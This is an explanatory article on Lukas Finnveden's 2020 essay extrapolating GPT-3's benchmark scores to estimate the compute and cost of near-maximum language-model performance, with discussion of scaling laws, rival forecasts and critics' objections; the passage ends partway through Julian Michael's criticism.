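# Lukas Finnveden's "Extrapolating GPT-N performance": forecasting human-level language models from GPT-3's benchmark scores

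## GPT-3's test scores and the question of human level

*Extrapolating GPT-N performance* is an essay that Lukas Finnveden published in December 2020, under the name Lanrian, on the web forum LessWrong. In May of that year, OpenAI had described its language model GPT-3 and published test scores for it and seven smaller models of the same design. Finnveden used those scores to project how much more computation a model of this kind would need to score close to the maximum. He estimated that it would need at least about 1,000 times as much as GPT-3, costing around $1 billion at 2020 prices. He thought it more likely than not that 100,000 to 1 million times as much would be enough, costing $100 billion to $1 trillion.

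### Tokens, loss and compute

During training, a model like GPT-3 repeatedly takes in a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of a word). The training procedure then adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers inside the network, so that the token that actually came next gets a slightly higher probability.

The measure of success is the loss, or cross-entropy. The loss on a single token is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the right token, and papers report the average over a large body of text. If the model gave the right token a probability of 50%, the loss on that token is 0.69; at 10%, it is 2.3. GPT-3's average loss was about 1.73, the same as if it had given every right token a probability of 18%. Some papers instead report perplexity, which is *e* raised to the power of the loss. GPT-3's perplexity was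 about 5.6, roughly the uncertainty of a fair draw among five or six tokens.

No model can get the loss down to zero, because human writing is not fully predictable. The reducible loss is the part that a better model could remove, and in 2020 nobody knew how much of GPT-3's loss of 1.73 was reducible.

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations, or FLOP, used to train a model. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) estimates it at about six FLOP per parameter per token. Each parameter is used in one multiplication and one addition when the model makes a prediction, and calculating the adjustments to the parameters takes about twice as many operations. Training a model with N parameters on D tokens therefore takes about 6 × N × D FLOP. For GPT-3, this is 6 × 175 billion × 300 billion, or about 3.14 × 10²³ FLOP. Training compute is also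 often given in petaflop/s-days. One petaflop/s-day is the number of operations a machine performs in a day at 10¹⁵ operations per second, and GPT-3 took 3,640 petaflop/s-days to train.

### Eight models and their scores

In *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020) trained models of eight sizes, from 125 million parameters to 175 billion for GPT-3 itself. They trained each on 300 billion tokens, mostly from filtered web pages, with some from books and Wikipedia. The smallest model was therefore trained on 2,400 tokens per parameter, and the largest on fewer than two.

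The team then tested all eight models on dozens of benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions with known answers. Researchers at the time usually trained a model further on thousands of examples of each test before scoring it, but Brown and colleagues left the parameters unchanged. In their few-shot setting, the prompt contained worked examples, typically 10 to 100, followed by a new question, and the model had to infer the task from the examples. Finnveden cared about this setting because a model that has seen so few examples has less chance to exploit accidental regularities in a test. He would be far more impressed by a single model that matched people on nearly all the benchmarks this way than by a specially trained model that matched them on any one benchmark.

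Two of Finnveden's examples show what the questions are like. WinoGrande tests whether a model can tell whom a pronoun refers to. In one question, Robert got up at nine and Samuel at six, so "he" had less time to get ready for school. Working out that "he" is Robert requires knowing that getting up later leaves less time before school. To score a model, the experimenters replace the pronoun with each name and check which one makes the model assign a higher probability to the rest of the sentence. ANLI tests inference. The model gets a passage and a claim, and has to judge whether the passage supports the claim, contradicts it or leaves it open. In Finnveden's example, the passage explains that melee weapons are for hand-to-hand combat, unlike ranged weapons. The claim is that melee weapons are good for both kinds of combat, which the passage contradicts. ANLI is harder than it looks, because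 its makers paid people to write questions that fooled an earlier language model.

The table gives few-shot results from Brown and colleagues on WinoGrande and LAMBADA. Guessing scores 50% on WinoGrande and close to 0% on LAMBADA, where the model must supply the last word of a passage.

| Parameters | Training compute (FLOP) | WinoGrande (% correct) | LAMBADA (% correct) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 125 million | 2.3 × 10²⁰ | 51.3 | 22.0 |
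| 350 million | 6.4 × 10²⁰ | 52.6 | 40.4 |
| 760 million | 1.4 × 10²¹ | 57.5 | 63.2 |
| 1.3 billion | 2.4 × 10²¹ | 59.1 | 57.0 |
| 2.7 billion | 4.8 × 10²¹ | 62.6 | 78.1 |
| 6.7 billion | 1.2 × 10²² | 67.4 | 79.1 |
| 13 billion | 2.3 × 10²² | 70.0 | 81.3 |
| 175 billion | 3.1 × 10²³ | 77.7 | 86.4 |

People score 94.0% on WinoGrande, so GPT-3 was a bit more than halfway from chance to human level. On ANLI, the seven smaller models did no better than chance (33%), while GPT-3 scored about 40% on the hardest round.

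### What the scaling laws predict

For the loss, there was already a way to add them. Kaplan and colleagues, also at OpenAI, had trained a large number of models with between 768 and 1.5 billion parameters and found that the loss fell along remarkably regular curves. With enough data, it depended on size as

L(N) = (8.8 × 10¹³ / N)^0.076

so that doubling the parameters multiplies the loss by 0.95. Data and compute had power laws of their own, and a further formula, the one Finnveden would build on, combined parameters with data. The exponent for compute was about 0.05. Ten times the compute, well spent, therefore lowers the loss by some 11%. Well spent, on their account, meant a model about five times larger and only twice as much text. That advice led to very large models such as GPT-3, as *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) recounts. GPT-3 in turn extended the compute trend by two orders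 of magnitude with only a slight departure from the curve.

These laws are fits to data, and nobody has derived them from first principles. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a textbook treatment, calls such a law a local empirical model, because different experimental regimes can have different slopes. Still, in 2020 anyone with a calculator could forecast the loss of a model trained with a thousand times as much compute as GPT-3 and have some reason to believe the result.

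The calculator could not give that model's score on WinoGrande. The loss is an average over all tokens, and as Brown and colleagues point out, the training objective counts every token equally, regardless of its importance. Most tokens in a newspaper article are easy or unimportant. A model might lower its loss by getting better at punctuation and stock phrases, or at working out who "he" is, and the average does not distinguish the two. Kaplan and colleagues called for work on whether lower loss would mean better results on language tasks, and warned that smooth progress in the loss could hide abrupt changes in ability.

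Arithmetic is an example of this. The 13-billion-parameter model added and subtracted two-digit numbers correctly only about half the time, while GPT-3 got 100% on the additions and 98.9% on the subtractions. The formula above has the loss falling by about 18% over the same step in size, and no one could have predicted from that figure that the larger model would learn to add.

### Gwern's estimate

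Before Finnveden extrapolated GPT-3's benchmark scores, others had tried to forecast human-level AI without them. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher on AI timelines, asked on LessWrong where human level would fall on the loss curves in the GPT-3 paper. He suspected that predicting internet text as well as a person does might require general intelligence equal to a person's. If so, forecasters could estimate when to expect such an intelligence by finding when the loss would reach human level.

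The pseudonymous writer Gwern worked out an answer, using a curve from a figure in the GPT-3 paper:

L = 2.57 × C^(−0.048)

with C in petaflop/s-days. Put in GPT-3's 3,640 and the loss comes out at 1.73, as it should. Gwern then assumed that people have about half GPT-3's loss, or 0.86, and solved for the compute. The result is 8 billion petaflop/s-days, which is 2.2 million times what GPT-3 took, or about 7 × 10²⁹ FLOP.

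Gwern estimated two dates when that much compute might become available. The first assumed that the compute used in the largest AI projects would keep doubling every 3.4 months, as it had in the preceding years. Gwern counted 22 doublings, which would take a little over six years, and arrived at 2027. (A factor of 2.2 million is closer to 21 doublings, but that moves the date by only a few months.) The second date depended on falling prices. GPT-3 had cost perhaps $5 million, so 2.2 million times as much compute would cost on the order of $10 trillion. Gwern assumed that better hardware and algorithms would together halve the cost of a given level of performance every 16 months. After 14 halvings, the cost would fall to about $1 billion in 2038.

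Gwern thought the earlier date a little unlikely, and the second calculation shows why. Even with prices halving every 16 months, the 2027 training run would have cost around $400 billion. The later date depends heavily on the halving time. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu et al.) later estimated from over 200 evaluations that the compute needed for a fixed level of performance had halved about every 8 months, with a 90% interval of 2 to 22 months. At 8 months, the price would fall to $1 billion around the start of 2029, not counting cheaper hardware.

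All this depends on the human figure, which was a guess. Nobody had measured people and GPT-3 on the same ordinary text. One set of numbers gave perplexities of 20.5 for GPT-3 and 12 for people, but Gwern noticed that the two came from different collections of text, and the 12 was extrapolated from people's ratings of sentences. Only LAMBADA seemed to allow a comparison. GPT-3's few-shot perplexity on it was 1.92, and OpenAI had once put the human value between 1 and 2 without giving a source. Gwern guessed that the human value was close to 1, because LAMBADA includes only passages whose last word two people had independently supplied. That gave GPT-3 about twice the human error, and probably more on a wider range of text. Gwern then applied the same factor of two to the loss on web text, which Finnveden and others found odd.

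The factor of two on LAMBADA is a ratio of perplexities, and halving the perplexity lowers the loss by 0.69, whatever the loss was. GPT-3's loss of 1.73 would therefore have to fall to 1.04. By the same formula, that takes about 40,000 times GPT-3's compute, rather than the 2.2 million times needed to halve the loss. Because the exponent is only 0.048, modest differences in the target loss produce enormous differences in the compute required.

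These values are also far outside the range of the data used to fit the formula. The formula has no floor, so it predicts that loss will approach zero as compute grows. Kaplan and colleagues expected their scaling laws to break down at or before roughly 10,000 petaflop/s-days, give or take a factor of ten, and Gwern's answer is nearly a million times that figure.

The guess proved wrong in its direction when researchers later gave people and models the same test. *Language Models Are Better than Humans at Next-Token Prediction* reports two experiments on web text, one measuring how often the first guess was right and the other measuring perplexity. In both, people did consistently worse than fairly small language models. The 2022 version of the paper cites an earlier, similar result, in which 50 people pooling their guesses on a podcast transcript got 28% of the words right and GPT-2, GPT-3's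 much smaller predecessor, got 36%. The people had hardly practised, whereas the models were trained on this task, but even so it is hard to see why a loss of 0.86 should mark the human level.

This is also a problem for Kokotajlo's idea. If a model predicts the next token better than people do but still scores sixteen points below them at working out what a pronoun refers to, that is some evidence that the first skill doesn't produce the second, at least not at the same time. An advantage of the benchmarks is that people have taken many of them too, which provides human scores to aim for. To use those scores, Finnveden needed a way to predict a model's benchmark results from its loss, which he could forecast.

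## How the scores were extended to larger models

In *Extrapolating GPT-N performance*, Finnveden plotted the benchmark scores of the eight existing models against their loss and continued the trend. To do this, he put the benchmarks on a common scale, chose a curve, and then worked out how much compute each further drop in loss would take.

### A common scale

Guessing earns far more on some tests than on others, so Finnveden rescaled every result:

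normalised score = (score − guessing) / (maximum − guessing)

Finnveden rescaled the scores so that answering at random or always giving the most common answer scores 0, and the best achievable result scores 1. Where he had a human score, he set the maximum about 5% above it. People score 94% on WinoGrande, so the maximum is about 99%. Guessing scores 50%, so GPT-3's 77.7% becomes (77.7 − 50) / (99 − 50), or 0.57. On the same scale, people score 0.90 and the smallest of the eight models scores 0.03.

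Finnveden called this normalisation quite rough, as the translation scores show. Translations are usually scored with BLEU, which measures overlap with a human translation on a scale from 0 to 100. He could not find good data on the highest attainable BLEU score, so he guessed 55. GPT-3 scored 39.2 from French into English, which gave it a normalised score of 0.71. If he had guessed 45, the normalised score would have been 0.87, leaving little room for improvement.

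He then sorted the benchmarks into 11 categories: translation, question answering, common sense, reading comprehension, sentence completion, pronoun puzzles such as WinoGrande, the SuperGLUE test suite, ANLI, arithmetic, scrambled words and SAT analogies. His overall score is the average of the category scores, so each category counts equally, however many tests it has. Arithmetic has ten tests, while the average category has about 4.5, so it would count for more in a plain average over the benchmarks. In Brown and colleagues' results, the average arithmetic score rose from under 18% for the 13-billion-parameter model to about 49% for GPT-3. That rise alone would add about six points to a plain average over some 50 benchmarks, but it adds only about three when the scores are averaged by category. The drawback is that a single set of SAT analogies counts as much as the eight tests in SuperGLUE.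 Finnveden thought the scheme was better than the alternative but hardly ideal.

### Loss instead of model size

Brown and colleagues had plotted their scores against the number of parameters. Finnveden thought this was a bad basis for extrapolation because all eight models had trained on the same 300 billion tokens. By the formula he used later in the calculation, a model with 125 million parameters needs only one or two billion tokens, while one of GPT-3's size needs about 310 billion. The smallest model therefore had a couple of hundred times as much text as it needed, and the largest had about as much as it needed. The extra text raised the small models' scores, so a line drawn through the points is too flat and understates how much a larger model would improve if its training text grew along with it.

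Loss avoids the problem because it reflects both a model's size and the text it trained on. Finnveden used the logarithm of the loss. Loss follows power laws, so equal steps along a logarithmic axis correspond to equal multiples of parameters, tokens or compute, and he could relabel the axis with any of these.

The method assumes that two models with the same loss will do about equally well on the benchmarks, regardless of their size or how much text they were trained on. Finnveden pointed out that it would fail if small models trained on a lot of text did systematically better or worse than large models trained on little text with the same loss. Later research mostly supports this assumption. Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, cite several studies in which models of different sizes, trained on different amounts of text, tended to get the same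 test results when their losses matched.

Scores on individual tests are less predictable. Lourie, Hu and Cho re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study and found smooth, predictable improvement in only 18 of them, or 39%. On the others, scores fell as the loss improved, went up and down, showed no trend, were too noisy to interpret or suddenly jumped. This is weaker evidence against Finnveden's extrapolation than the 39% figure suggests, because they were looking for a straight line after a simple transformation of the loss, so a task that followed a clean S-curve counted as irregular. Finnveden also averaged over many tests, and he expected the deviations on single benchmarks to cancel out.

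A more serious problem is their finding that the relation between loss and test scores depended on which text they used to measure the loss. On CoQA, a test of answering questions in conversation, models trained on one collection of text looked better than models trained on another when the researchers measured loss on web pages, but worse when they measured it on computer code. This doesn't affect Finnveden's fit, because the GPT-3 models shared both their training text and the text used to measure their loss. It may affect his extrapolation, because a far larger model would need text from new sources. Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Scale Experiments*, report a 2025 finding that models with equal loss have equal abilities as long as the training data stays the same, even if their architecture and way of splitting text into tokens differ. This evidence suggests that the assumption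 is fairly safe for a bigger GPT-3 trained on similar text, but less safe for a model trained on email or video transcripts.

Part of the loss is irreducible, so the real loss must eventually level off. Finnveden plotted the total loss, and his axis extends past that point. He suspected that benchmark scores would still keep improving with compute much as before, so the far end of the axis in effect measures compute.

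### Lines and sigmoids

On the finished graph, scores in most categories rose in nearly straight lines and at similar rates. Finnveden found this surprising for such different tasks, though he attributed some of it to researchers choosing tests of suitable difficulty for the models that existed at the time.

A straight line can't hold forever, because it eventually passes the maximum score. Finnveden expected some kind of S-curve, with scores that start at the level of guessing, climb, and then slowly approach the maximum. But when the data are noisy, it is hard to tell where such a curve will start to flatten until there are many points beyond the bend, and he had almost none. He settled for two simple curves, each with two adjustable numbers. One was the straight line. The other was a sigmoid that runs from 0 to 1 and is steepest at one half, which can be written as

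score = 1 / (1 + (L / L½)^k)

where L is the loss, L½ is the loss at which the score reaches one half, and k sets the steepness. Near the top, the shortfall from a perfect score is roughly (L / L½)^k, so errors shrink as a power of the loss. Finnveden thought this a natural way for scores to approach their limit, given that the loss is itself tied to compute by a power law.

The choice between the two makes a large difference, as the two biggest models show on WinoGrande. Between 13 billion and 175 billion parameters, the normalised score rose from 0.41 to 0.57, while the loss should have fallen by 18%. Continue the straight line through those two points and the score reaches the human 0.90 after the loss has fallen by another 34%. The sigmoid through the same points gets there only after a fall of 45%. (Two points are far too few for a forecast, and Finnveden fitted his curves to all eight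 models.)

Finnveden preferred the sigmoids as a median guess. He thought the straight lines would probably be too optimistic above 90%, though he wouldn't have been shocked if they held up until then. He thought the sigmoids were more likely to err by being too pessimistic, because they start to bend soon after the halfway mark and the data showed little sign of bending. He described this as speculation that could go either way.

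Three categories did not fit the pattern. On ANLI, only GPT-3 had scored clearly above chance, and the slope of a curve can't be estimated from one point, so Finnveden extrapolated ANLI with neither method. Scores on arithmetic and scrambled words stayed near the bottom for most of the range and then rose sharply. He fitted sigmoids to these scores, but not straight lines. He took the sharp rises as a sign that the tasks are narrow, meaning that once a model learns how to do one, it can do it every time.

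A commenter on the post offered a different explanation for the jumps in arithmetic and letter-puzzle scores. GPT-3 reads text as tokens, which do not show the letters or digits inside them. The commenter argued that a model must first memorise what a great many tokens contain, after which adding numbers or rearranging letters is straightforward. If so, writing numbers out digit by digit should make the curves much smoother and let far smaller models match GPT-3. Brown and colleagues had already noted that the letter puzzles require a model to break up its tokens. On this view, the jumps come largely from the way OpenAI encoded text, and there is less reason to expect similar ones in, say, reading comprehension.

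### The dispute over the curve

When Finnveden updated his graphs in 2023, the AI researcher Ethan Caballero objected that sigmoids do not accurately extrapolate neural network performance. He recommended a formula that he, Gupta and colleagues had published in *Broken Neural Scaling Laws* (2022), which describes performance as a series of power laws joined by gentle or sharp bends. They tested it against four older formulas on 20 language tasks, and it gave the best forecast on 75% of them. One of the older formulas, which includes Finnveden's sigmoid as a special case, was best on none of the language tasks and on about 14% of a larger set of image tasks.

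This is evidence against the sigmoid, but Finnveden had a reasonable reply. He doubted that his data points were clean enough to extrapolate from only the last few. He suggested that the practical version of Caballero's advice would be to fit a separate power law to the scores above one half. This assumes that how fast models rise above chance does little to predict how fast they approach the maximum score, which he found plausible.

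The paper supports his worry about noise. With a single bend, the formula has six adjustable numbers, and the GPT-3 family provides eight data points. Caballero and colleagues fitted the formula to the seven smaller models and predicted the eighth. They show several tests where this worked, but say that on many others the results varied so much that seven points were nowhere near enough.

No formula can predict a sharp bend that lies well beyond the data. Caballero and colleagues trained a tiny network to add four-digit numbers and found that its performance turned sharply upwards at around 415 training examples. They could predict the rest of the curve only if they included runs with at least 720 examples. Even in a simulation without noise, they needed runs that reached the bend. The network read numbers one digit at a time, so the way numbers are split into tokens cannot explain the jump,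 though a network trained only on addition is very different from GPT-3. The result suggests that Finnveden was right not to draw a curve for ANLI, where GPT-3 had barely begun to improve.

In *How predictable is language model benchmark performance?* (2023), the research group Epoch AI measured the error of sigmoid extrapolations on a larger collection of models than Finnveden's. It gathered results from 36 models spanning five orders of magnitude of compute and, like Finnveden, estimated each model's loss and fitted curves to the scores. It left the most advanced models out of the fit, then used the curves to predict their scores. One order of magnitude ahead, sigmoids missed the overall score on two large benchmark collections by an average of 6 percentage points. Individual tasks were less predictable. More than half of those predictions came within 10%, but some were far off. The error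 grew with distance, and Finnveden was extrapolating three to six orders of magnitude ahead.

### From loss to compute

To attach an amount of compute to each loss, Finnveden used a formula from Kaplan and colleagues that combines the number of parameters N with the number of tokens D:

L(N, D) = [(Nc / N)^(αN/αD) + Dc / D]^αD

The constants are αN = 0.076, αD = 0.103, Nc = 6.4 × 10¹³ and Dc = 1.8 × 10¹³. The first term in the brackets accounts for having too few parameters, and the second for having too little text. Many combinations of N and D give the same loss, and Finnveden wanted the one that minimizes 6 × N × D, the compute for a single pass through the text.

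A fixed loss means a fixed sum inside the brackets. Call the two terms x and y. N is then proportional to x^(−αD/αN), and D to 1/y, so N × D is smallest when x^(αD/αN) × y is largest. With x + y fixed, that happens when y = (αN/αD) × x, which gives

D = (αD/αN) × Dc × (N / Nc)^(αN/αD)

The exponent αN/αD is about 0.74, so a model with ten times the parameters needs about 5.5 times the text.

For a model with a trillion parameters, Nc / N is 64, so x is 64 to the power 0.738, or 21.5. The second term, y, is then 15.9, and Dc / y gives 1.13 × 10¹² tokens. One pass over these tokens takes 6 × 10¹² × 1.13 × 10¹², or 6.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP, about 22 times the compute used to train GPT-3. The loss is (21.5 + 15.9)^0.103, or 1.45. In general, ten times the compute lowers the loss by just under 10%.

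Kaplan and colleagues' compute law looks like the more obvious choice, but it contradicts their data law if both are extended far enough. The compute law assumes that the amount of text grows very slowly, roughly as the 0.26 power of compute. According to the data law, that growth in text allows the loss to fall only as about the 0.03 power of compute, whereas the compute law has it falling as the 0.05 power. The compute law therefore eventually predicts a lower loss than the data law allows. For this reason, Kaplan and colleagues expected their laws to break down at around 10¹² parameters, and they conjectured that a model of that size might have learned everything predictable about language.

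Finnveden adopted a less dramatic explanation from later work at OpenAI. Larger models learn more from each token, so they need fewer passes through the text. The compute law includes this saving, while L(N, D) describes models trained until they stop improving, however many passes that takes. But the saving must end once a model learns all it can in a single pass, and from then on L(N, D) with 6 × N × D FLOP should be the better guide. Finnveden also placed the crossover at about a trillion parameters. With the constants above, the curves meet nearer 4 × 10¹³, because they are nearly parallel and a small change in any constant moves the crossing a long way. The discrepancy matters little, since at a trillion parameters the two laws differ by only a factor of about 2.3 in the compute they require for the same loss.

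Finnveden also estimated the other errors in this step. GPT-3 had used about six times the minimum compute that his formula gives for its loss, and he thought the formula was unlikely to be too low by more than that. Using a second set of constants from the same paper raised his estimates by a factor of two to five. In 2022, DeepMind overturned the formula by showing that parameters and text should grow at the same rate, which he had not foreseen. He switched to the new laws in 2023. Lourie and colleagues (2026) recount how later researchers traced the disagreement between the old and new laws to details such as which parameters to count and how carefully to tune small models.

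The choice of curve changes the compute estimate by much more than a factor of six. On WinoGrande, the straight line requires a further 34% fall in loss, which by this formula takes about 14,000 times as much compute. The sigmoid requires a 45% fall, which takes about 800,000 times as much.

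## What the forecast said and how it was received

Finnveden estimated that near-maximum benchmark scores would require at least about 1,000 times GPT-3's compute. If developers simply kept making the same kind of model larger, he thought 100,000 to 1,000,000 times as much would more likely than not be enough. He would have been somewhat surprised if a 100-fold increase were enough, but he thought a 10,000-fold increase might be.

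To convert computation into dollars, he started with a
figure of 1.2 × 10¹⁷ FLOP per dollar from a draft report on AI timelines by Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at the grantmaker Open Philanthropy. He doubled it to 2.4 × 10¹⁷ because he thought models like GPT-3 make good use of their hardware. At that rate, GPT-3 would cost about $1.3 million. Gwern had assumed $5 million, and using that figure would make all of Finnveden's totals about four times as high.

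The table shows what the forecast implies at 2020 prices. The sizes and amounts of text for the larger models come from the formula Finnveden used to convert loss into compute. The price per word assumes that the cost of running a model is proportional to its size.

| Compute relative to GPT-3 | Training cost | Parameters | Training tokens | Price per word |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (GPT-3) | $1.3 million | 175 billion | 300 billion | 0.006 cents |
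| 1,000 | $1.3 billion | 9 trillion | 6 trillion | 0.3 cents |
| 100,000 | $130 billion | 130 trillion | 41 trillion | 4 cents |
| 1,000,000 | $1.3 trillion | 480 trillion | 110 trillion | 15 cents |

A training run of about $1 billion was already conceivable in 2020. The cost was close to DeepMind's annual spending, and Finnveden thought it was within a factor of ten of the total investment in OpenAI. The $130 billion run would have used all of Google's cash.

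### From dollars to years

Finnveden thought better software would make training cheaper, though a shortage of good text might make it more expensive. Taking both into account, he lowered his central estimate of the cost by about a factor of ten, to $10–100 billion. He expected hardware improvements over the next five to ten years to lower it by another factor of ten, to $1–10 billion.

Finnveden did not name a year, but counting five to ten years from December 2020 gives roughly 2025 to 2030. For that range to be right, the curves must be right, software and hardware must each improve by a factor of ten in that time, and someone must be willing to spend $1–10 billion on training a single model.

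The software assumption was fairly cautious. Finnveden would not have been surprised if, within five years, new architectures or training methods used 10 to 100 times less compute, and a roughly tenfold reduction would be enough if text stayed plentiful.

The hardware assumption was more optimistic. Over the previous 40 to 50 years, computing had become ten times cheaper every three to four years, but over the previous 12 years it had done so only once. The prices buyers actually paid, as opposed to prices at release, had fallen even more slowly, at a rate that would take 17 years to make computing ten times cheaper. But the combined multiply-and-add operations that neural networks rely on had become about ten times cheaper in five years, as manufacturers built more specialised chips. Cotra's best guess was that computing would become ten times cheaper every eight to nine years. Finnveden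 thought faster progress was plausible but was quite unsure.

The price reaches $1–10 billion around 2029 at Cotra's rate and around 2037 at the 17-year rate. But a company willing to spend ten times as much would not have to wait for cheaper hardware, so the date depends at least as much on budgets as on hardware prices.

### Text and the price of a word

Finnveden's graph showed two possible obstacles to larger models. One was the supply of text. Common Crawl, the largest public collection of web pages, contained a little over a trillion tokens. By his formula, a model trained with only about 22 times GPT-3's compute would use nearly all of them.

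Finnveden also considered other sources of training data. Adding languages other than English would only about double the supply of text. Google's search index might hold 10 to 100 times as many words as Common Crawl, though probably of lower quality. Google had also scanned more than 40 million books, which he estimated contained about 4 trillion words of good text. Speech on YouTube would add perhaps another trillion words, and learning to predict the video itself could add far more data, though with less information per byte. Some companies could also train on private emails and documents.

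Finnveden concluded from this that developers could probably get at least ten times as much text as Common Crawl. By his formula, that is enough text to train with about 5,000 times GPT-3's compute. This would reach his lower bound but not his central estimate, which needs something like 40 to 100 times as much text as Common Crawl. He would have been surprised if useful data ran out completely, but he wouldn't have been shocked if poorer sources made training up to ten times as expensive.

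The other obstacle was the cost of using the model once it existed. OpenAI charged one cent for about 250 tokens from GPT-3, and a model some 180 times larger would cost a cent per word. That is what a person earns per word when reading or writing 15 words a minute for $10 an hour. Freelance writers charged 3 to 30 cents a word, so at 2020 prices a model in the range of Finnveden's central estimate would have cost about as much as a freelancer, and users would have paid for the text it read as well as the text it wrote. He thought this could seriously limit its use for small, menial jobs, as long as it was worse than people at all of them.

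By Finnveden's formula, ten times the training compute produces a model only 3.8 times larger, because the rest of the compute is used to train on more text. If hardware becomes ten times cheaper and the training budget stays the same, each word from the new, larger model therefore costs about 2.7 times less than a word from the old one. Finnveden expected the price to be below one cent a word if hardware and algorithms made running a model at least ten times cheaper.

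### What such a model could do

Finnveden thought a model with near-maximum scores would be more than good enough to automate many specific tasks, though putting it to work could still take years. His examples, taken from Cotra's report, were customer service and telemarketing, personal-assistant tasks such as scheduling and booking, and research assistance such as copy-editing, finding citations, summarising papers and writing routine code. Some of these seemed possible with models of GPT-3's size, given enough engineering. He expected people to automate each task the cheapest way they could, so he regarded his figures as a very shaky upper bound on the cost.

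The benchmarks are more relevant to some of these jobs than to others. Answering factual questions and searching a text for information are plainly useful in customer service. None of the benchmarks tested writing code, but Finnveden included coding because GPT-3 already did it well and he assumed it would improve along with the other language tasks.

Finnveden did not think such a model would automate most economic activity or otherwise transform society, though he wanted substantial resources devoted to preparing for that possibility. The tests are easy for people, so even a perfect score would not be direct evidence of superhuman ability. He also thought the scores were little evidence of whether a model could make long-term plans, deeply understand a particular person or come up with new scientific ideas. His best guess was that the model would still be much worse than people at many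 important tasks, although some simple variation on it might be very capable.

The steady trend also led Finnveden to expect fewer surprises from scaling. GPT-3 had performed about as well as the results from smaller models suggested it would. He reasoned that if the most valuable abilities depend on doing well at many different tasks, a larger model is unlikely to gain them all at once, and progress is also less likely to stop suddenly. He made an exception for narrow abilities such as arithmetic.

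### The comparison with Cotra's report

In her draft report, Cotra tried to estimate when someone would build transformative AI, meaning AI that changes society as much as the industrial revolution did. Her central model estimates how many operations a human brain performs per second, multiplies that by ten because neural networks are probably less efficient, and converts the result into a number of parameters. It then uses scaling laws to estimate how many training examples a network of that size would need.

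The compute per example depends on the horizon length, Cotra's term for how much data it takes to tell whether a small change to the network made it better or worse at the task. For GPT-3 this is a single token, which a person reads in about a quarter of a second. Learning a new skill might have a horizon 100,000 times as long. The network would have about the same number of parameters, but training it would take 100,000 times as much compute.

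Finnveden could compare his result with Cotra's because, if a network needs about as many parameters for long tasks as for short ones, the size at which a GPT-like model masters short language tests is an estimate of the size needed for everything else. In his extrapolation, models reached near-maximum scores close to Cotra's median parameter count, which he took as some evidence that her median was about right. Her 80% interval ran from 3 × 10¹¹ parameters, not much more than GPT-3 has, to 10¹⁸. For comparison, the human brain has about 2 × 10¹⁴ synapses, the connections between nerve cells that correspond roughly to parameters.

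Finnveden was unsure whether horizon length was even a coherent idea. He also thought that the benchmarks cover only a small part of what people can do in a quarter of a second, and only in language, so mastering them is probably easier than reaching human level on all short tasks. But scaling up GPT-3 and showing it a few examples may also be an inefficient way to get there, and researchers who set out to do it might find a much better one within a few years. On balance, he thought his extrapolation was slightly more likely to overestimate than underestimate the number of parameters needed.

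Asya Bergal, whose study of hardware prices Finnveden had used, reviewed the post for the *Alignment Newsletter* in early 2021. She found it quite noteworthy that the estimate based on test scores agreed with the one based on the brain, and she became more confident that both were in the right range for human-like abilities.

The agreement is some evidence, but not much. Cotra's interval is so wide that it contains all three of the larger models in the table above, from the 9 trillion parameters of Finnveden's lower bound to the 480 trillion at the top of his central range. Only the closeness to her median is very informative, and his choice of curve can change his estimate by a factor of ten in parameters. The match also depends on Kaplan and colleagues' rule for dividing compute between parameters and text. Under the rule that replaced it in 2022, the same compute goes into a smaller model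 trained on more text.

### Kokotajlo's use of the forecast

Daniel Kokotajlo drew a bolder conclusion a few months later, in *Fun with +12 OOMs of Compute* (2021). He asked readers to imagine that computers had become a trillion times faster in 2016, so that OpenAI could use 10³⁵ FLOP on a model instead of the roughly 10²³ it actually used. Cotra's distribution implied about a 50% chance that somebody would then have built transformative AI by the end of 2020. Kokotajlo put the chance at 90%, and said he would have put it at 99% before allowing for other people's views and for things he had not thought of. He estimated that someone who answers 80% should expect transformative AI around 2040, about ten years earlier than Cotra did.

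Kokotajlo supported his answer with five imaginary projects, including a brain-sized game player and a simulation of evolution. He used Finnveden's forecast in the project built on "GPT-7", a model with 10¹⁷ parameters trained on the world's text, audio and video. He wrote that an increase of four orders of magnitude in both parameters and training time was predicted to give near-optimal scores on everything OpenAI had tested GPT-3 on. GPT-7 would have almost six, so he concluded that it would be superhuman at all of those tasks. Finnveden's central estimate requires a smaller increase, about three to three and a half orders of magnitude more parameters than GPT-3.

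In Kokotajlo's scenario, transforming the world takes more than high test scores. Engineers combine a vast number of calls to GPT-7 into what he called bureaucracies, in which some calls divide up a task, others do the parts and others combine the results. The engineers then run 50,000 of these bureaucracies against one another, keep the best and repeat. Finnveden's curves have no bearing on whether that would work, and a reviewer of Kokotajlo's post criticized this part, writing that the examples described how much compute went in but not what came out. The reviewer also asked what the larger numbers would add, since researchers could already have tried a smaller version with GPT-3. Kokotajlo agreed that he could have argued this much more fully. He had left the argument out partly for length and partly because he was wary of publishing designs for powerful AI.

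Kokotajlo's post also cited Gwern for the claim that a brain-sized model would predict text as well as a person after about 10³⁰ FLOP. In a footnote, Kokotajlo passed on Finnveden's objections to this extrapolation. Finnveden's objections were that Gwern had started from GPT-3's results on LAMBADA but assumed they would improve only as fast as next-word prediction in general, when they were in fact improving much faster, and that Gwern had ignored the expected change in the scaling law for very large models.

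Finnveden instead suggested that, if progress continued as before, about 10²⁷ FLOP might reduce a model's errors to the level of paid online workers on the benchmarks most like next-word prediction. If progress slowed to the general rate, reaching that level on LAMBADA would take about 10³⁰ FLOP. At his price per FLOP, 10²⁷ would cost about $4 billion and 10³⁰ about $4 trillion.

### Julian Michael's objections

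The most detailed criticism came from the language researcher Julian Michael, in the comments on Finnveden's post. He considered himself a sceptic about scaling by LessWrong's standards, and he doubted that high scores on these tests would mean what Finnveden hoped.

Michael argued that the human scores were a problem, because when people score below 100%, the cause is often the test rather than the difficulty of the task. Workers who label the examples have little context, so they interpret ambiguous questions differently and disagree about the answers. Inference tests are notorious for this. A model that picks any plausible answer to an ambiguous question will score as well as a person, even if it misses the cues that would lead a careful reader to prefer one interpretation. Specially trained models had already roughly matched people on SuperGLUE without anyone considering them transformative.

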